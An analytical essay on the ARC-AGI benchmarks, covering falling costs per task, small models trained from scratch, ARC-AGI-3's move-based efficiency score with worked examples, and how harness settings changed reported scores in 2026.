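ARC Prize was discussing the Grand Prize, so the claim about efficiency most naturally refers to reaching 85% within Kaggle's limits. On that reading, the claim looks wrong, because four teams reached that score within those limits in under a year. Because four teams succeeded, rather than one with a unique idea, the necessary methods were probably widely available, although teams in an open competition can also learn from one another.

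The claim becomes as hard to test as ARC Prize's earlier call for novel systems if a defender says that the winners did have new ideas. It would have been more useful to name a score and a cost that engineering alone would not reach.

ARC Prize may also have had learning efficiency in mind. The same article criticizes current AI because its reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is tied to the model's existing knowledge. Low-cost answers from a heavily trained model do not address that criticism.

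### Whether an expensive score predicts a cheap one

Chollet expected o3-preview's costs to fall quickly, and on the same benchmark they did. The level of performance that cost $4,560 per task in December 2024 cost $11.64 a year later and $0.02 seven months after that. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task in December 2025. By July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash had beaten that score at $0.04 per task, a fall of about 390-fold. A system running on Kaggle's hardware reached Gemini 3 Deep Think's score of 84.6% ten months after Deep Think did.

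This pattern plausibly arises because developers can use the results of expensive searches to train later models. A search finds correct answers that a model would rarely produce in one try. If a program or a known answer can confirm them, a developer can train the next model on the reasoning that led to them, and that model will need fewer tries.

Because of that mechanism, an expensive score predicts later results well on the same kind of task but poorly on a new kind. Someone who used o3-preview's result in December 2024 to predict cheap success on ARC-AGI-1 would have been right, but the same prediction for the released o3 on ARC-AGI-2 would have been badly wrong, since the model scored 2.9%.

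Costs may also fall more slowly and less reliably on tasks that lack ARC's advantages. The benchmark had prize money, public practice tasks and answers that a computer can check, and every large AI company reported scores on it. ARC-AGI-3 is still expensive. A run by GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Cheap answers after costly training

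NVARC's low cost per task depended on earlier training. NVIDIA, whose researchers built the system, says they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model. Vahdati and colleagues give the number of synthetic training puzzles as 103,000 in one place and 266,000 in another. Even the lower figure is about 100 times the number of training puzzles ARC Prize supplies.

One of the cheapest systems of 2026, BDH-CQ from the AI company Pathway, has a similar advantage. It solves 29.5% of ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per task, according to *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, whose author received the material from Pathway. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scores 34.2% at 11 times the cost. But Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* acknowledges that the company specialised its model for visual puzzles, while the commercial models are general-purpose. BDH-CQ is the better choice for someone who only wants grid puzzles solved,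 but judging which system learns more efficiently would require the training cost of both.

The cost of Vakde's own model, by contrast, includes all of its training. He started with a small transformer (the type of neural network used in most language models) with random parameters, trained it for an hour and a half on one rented graphics card, and then ran it on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It scored 44%, and training and running it cost $0.67 in total. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

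The model learns from roughly a thousand human-made puzzles and copies of them with the colours swapped or the grids rotated. Its training data includes the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, but not the outputs it has to predict. Each puzzle also has its own set of adjustable numbers, called an embedding, which comes to represent that puzzle's rule. The model uses the embedding to determine which rule to apply to the test input.

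Vakde tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time. The score fell to 24% without the embeddings, and also when the model processed each grid as a single line of cells instead of encoding position in three dimensions. The second result agrees with evidence that language models often fail on ARC because they lose information about which cells are next to each other.

Vakde's earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5% for $2. He estimated that it was 333 times cheaper than the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award with 45% on ARC-AGI-1. This implies that the Tiny Recursive Model cost about $670 in total, a thousand times as much as Vakde's current model, which scores nearly the same.

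Another developer's results make it more believable that a small model can do this. N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* lists a network with 50 million parameters that solved 9% of the same public tasks after ordinary training. It reached 47.75% after further training on the evaluation puzzles' examples and generating 128 candidate answers per puzzle. Most of its score therefore came from adapting to the evaluation puzzles.

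Vakde's model learned from the examples in the evaluation puzzles, as a solver is supposed to, and the answers stayed hidden. Critics were therefore wrong to call this training on the test. A better objection is that the model trains on all the evaluation puzzles together, while a person sees them one at a time. When Vakde trained a separate model on each puzzle, the score fell to 20%. But those models were also trained without the ordinary training puzzles, so the drop does not show how much the original model gained from the other evaluation puzzles.

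Training on everything at once also makes cost per task misleading. The total of $0.67 comes to less than $0.002 per puzzle across 400 puzzles. But if the model had to train again to learn one new puzzle, that puzzle would cost close to the full $0.67, compared with two cents using DeepSeek V4 Flash. Vakde accepts this criticism and now reports the total cost instead.

His score is also not directly comparable with the semi-private scores above, because the public tasks are easier and he could see which design choices worked on them. Success with the same approach on unpublished tasks would be more convincing. Encouragingly, Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, well above NVARC's 24% in 2025. He does not say how many synthetic puzzles went into its training.

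Vakde's model solves half as many tasks as DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it is arguably more efficient by Chollet's definition because it starts with no learned knowledge and sees very little data. CompressARC, another entry that ARC Prize honoured in 2025, goes further by training only on the puzzle it is solving. It has 76,000 parameters and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a home graphics card. It looks worse than a commercial model on cost and time per puzzle, although it learns far more relative to the amount of data it sees.

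Vakde proposes that ARC Prize plot such models on a separate chart and ban synthetic puzzles for the first two versions. A separate chart is a good idea because costs that include training are not comparable with costs that exclude it. A ban would work for Kaggle entries, whose code and data others can inspect. For commercial models, it would depend on companies reporting their training data honestly, and that is the part of the record outsiders can check least.

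## Counting actions instead of dollars in ARC-AGI-3

Cost per task measures how much money a system spends on a task, not how much experience it needs to learn. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring learning, because a system can find out how the games work only by making moves, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

### Moves as experience

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell, and the game responds with a new grid. Nothing happens between moves, so the player can think for as long as it likes. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

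In the older puzzles, every solver gets the same examples, but in a game the player decides how much evidence to collect. One player may learn what a key does by pressing it once, while another needs ten presses. The number of moves is therefore a rough measure of experience, which Chollet's formula counts against a system along with prior knowledge.

The number of moves is only a rough measure of learning because players also need moves to carry out a plan once they know the rules. If a level takes at least 15 moves for someone who already understands it, a person who finishes in 20 used five to learn the rules, and a system that finishes in 40 used 25. The system made twice as many moves in total but five times as many to learn the rules. ARC Prize estimates the minimum number of moves for its games but bases the score on the total.

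### The formula with numbers

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. If people complete a level in *h* moves and the system completes it in *a* moves, the paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level score as

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

If a person finishes a level in 20 moves and a system takes 40, the system scores (20/40)², or 25%. With 100 moves it would score 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

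The game score *E* is an average in which later levels count for more. For a game with *n* levels,

*E* = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*).

*E* also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The table shows a made-up game with five levels, including the one above.

| Level | Person's moves | System's moves | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
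|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.3, so the game score is 6.3/15, or 42%. The system did not finish the last level, which capped its score at 10/15, or 67%.

The weights reduce the effect of luck. The first level is a tutorial that a random player may complete. In the game ls20, random moves win the first level about once in 355 tries. ARC Prize scores each level separately because a long level would otherwise dominate the total. In the game vc33, for example, people take about 50 moves to complete the sixth level and fewer than five to complete the first.

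The table caps each level score at 115%, following ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The paper's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%. In this example, the higher cap would raise the game score only to 44%.

The limit matters more for scores near the top. A system that earned the maximum on the first four levels could take about 20% more moves than people on the fifth and still score 100% for the game under a 115% limit, or about 68% more under a 132% limit. Under either limit, a system can score 100% without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize describes that score as matching or beating people on every level.

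### Whose moves set the standard

The value of *h* comes from people playing a game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many moves they made and uses the median person's count. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.

The standard was stricter at launch in March 2026. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize used the second-best of ten players as the standard. Level scores were also capped at 100%. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the change to the median and the higher cap.

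The change to the median was meant to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, a player could make an early choice that ruled out the lowest number of moves, with no way to know it at the time. The higher limit lets extra efficiency on some levels help offset a weaker result on another. Previously, someone who easily beat the standard on every level but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize found that the two changes together raised human and AI scores by only about half a point.

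The median is still a demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 players finished the game bp35, so the standard for its last level depends on two people. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two people finished each one.

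### Thinking that costs no moves

The count leaves out all computation between moves. ARC Prize argues that counting moves penalises brute force, and it does when a system tries things out in the game itself. But a system that has worked out the rules can write its own copy of the game and search there without adding to its move count.

Suppose a level requires a specific sequence of ten key presses. With five keys, there are about 9.8 million possible sequences. Trying them in the real game would ruin the score. A computer that tests a million sequences a second in its own copy of the game would try them all in about ten seconds, then play the winning one in ten moves.

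In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plans within the program. The system scored 98.98% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

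Those scores also benefit from a second try, which helps in the same way as taking more samples. If a game scored below 80%, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the run with the higher official score. The moves in the discarded run did not count, whereas ARC Prize gave its human players one attempt.

Planning in a private copy of the game is fair. People also think ahead without moving, and a system can plan only after it has learned the rules, which is what the benchmark is meant to test. However, a system could also find the rules by blind search, generating many possible programs and keeping those that reproduce the grids it has seen. A high efficiency score is therefore good evidence that a system needed few observations, but weak evidence that its search was well guided. The same was true of o3-preview's score, since the system could draft 1,024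 answers from the same few examples.

Counting moves also does not account for prior knowledge, so practice on similar games could raise a score, as it can with the puzzles. ARC Prize tries to limit this by making the private games different from the public ones, and it tests only models that, as far as it knows, have had no special preparation.

### Objections to the scoring

Squaring the ratio gives a system that finishes every level in twice as many moves as people a score of 25%, which makes a slow but complete solution look like a failure. ARC Prize replies that the unsquared score of 50% would be too generous to distinguish this system from one close to human efficiency. The formula takes its general approach from a robot navigation measure that does not square the ratio. How heavily to penalise extra moves is a choice that Chollet's definition does not determine.

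A single score also doesn't show how a system fell short. In a game with five levels, a system that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. So does one that finishes all five with 58% more moves than people on each. Reporting the share of levels completed alongside the score would distinguish a system that failed to understand the game from one that was a little inefficient.

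ARC Prize stops a system on a level once it has used five times as many moves as the human standard. It gives cost as the reason, and considers the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly earns less than 4%. This reasoning overlooks the later levels, which a system can reach only by finishing the earlier ones. Suppose a system matches people on four of five levels but needs six times as many moves on the second. Without the limit, it would score 87%. If the limit ends the game, as ARC Prize's description suggests, the system would score 7%. The limit may matter little for a system that hardly understands any level, but it could badly underrate one that is slow on an early level and would do well on later ones.

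The models are instructed to win but aren't told that using fewer moves raises their score. The comparison with people is still reasonable, since participants earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for solving it quickly. But a model might use fewer moves if asked, so the score reflects its default behavior as well as its ability.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 in first place at 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5% for about $10,000, according to posts collected in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

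Scores rose quickly from July. The table gives results on the semi-private games under two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
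|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which tested it only at high effort. Faisal gives the standard scores for the last three models. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not name the harness, but the score is so far above the model's standard result that the run almost certainly used the adapter.

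With the adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. This suggests it won by understanding the games rather than finding solutions by chance, although its rules would also have let it search between moves.

High scores on the older puzzles did not guarantee high scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 had a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The games may require abilities that the puzzles do not, the puzzle scores may owe a lot to practice on similar material, or the harness may have lowered the game scores. For GPT-5.6, there is direct evidence that the harness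 contributed.

### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% and found two problems with the official harness.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept the earlier moves and some short notes but not the plans behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. On a level like the sixth one in vc33, which takes people about 50 moves, the harness would have dropped the first moves before the end of the level.

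OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for each setting, so we can't tell which helped more.

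Here, better memory let the model use fewer moves, because it could build on what it had learned, and fewer tokens, because it did not have to learn it again. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

ARC Prize had a good reason for its plain harness. Before launch, it paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on others. On a variant of the game tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained strategies that suited some games and not others, so a high score would partly have measured its designers' skill.

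That objection does not apply to OpenAI's settings, which contain no information about the games. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he distinguished general settings that any customer can use from harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

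Using the adapter can change the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapter but trails by 11 points without it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human participants could remember their thoughts between moves. The standard harness tests how well a model can learn while relying on its own notes, which is a useful but different skill.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% for this reason. Under the standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. If OpenAI's settings had also tripled the older model's score on the semi-private games, the improvement with the adapter would be very large too, from roughly 22% to 99.9%.

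### Why more reasoning cost Astra less

o3-preview had to spend about 170 times as much to gain 12 points. GPT-6 Astra's score rose with more reasoning while its total cost fell.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
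| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

ARC Prize attributes this to Astra finishing games in fewer moves at higher effort. Each move requires a new request to the model, which must reread the history before it reasons about the next one. A better decision therefore avoids the extra requests that a worse one would have led to.

Needing fewer moves can save more than the extra thinking costs, as an example with partly invented numbers shows. TNW gives Astra's prices as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. OpenAI found that each grid cell takes about one token, so reading a history of 175,000 characters would cost about $1.75 per move. Suppose Astra writes 2,000 tokens per move at medium effort and needs 200 moves. Each move then costs $1.85, and the game costs $370. If it writes 10,000 tokens per move at maximum effort but needs only 100 moves, each move costs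 $2.25 and the game costs $225, which is 39% less. Discounts for text that the model has already read would make the saving smaller.

Extra samples on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle cannot save anything in this way, because the puzzle ends when the system submits its answers. Each sample adds its full cost even if an earlier one was right.

The saving also depends on the harness. When reasoning effort rose from medium to maximum, the cost fell by 46% with the standard harness but by only 10% with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra already scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, so there were few wasted moves left to cut. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

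Astra beat the median person on moves but cost roughly nine to 18 times as much. Its 99.9% run cost $342 for each of the 55 games. At Astra's prices, that is enough for up to 6.8 million output tokens per game, none of which count towards the score. ARC Prize paid people about $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. That comes to roughly $19 per solved game if they solved them all, or about $39 at the 42% success rate on the public games.

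Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's leaderboard, but ARC Prize presented Astra's results as the leaderboard's best.
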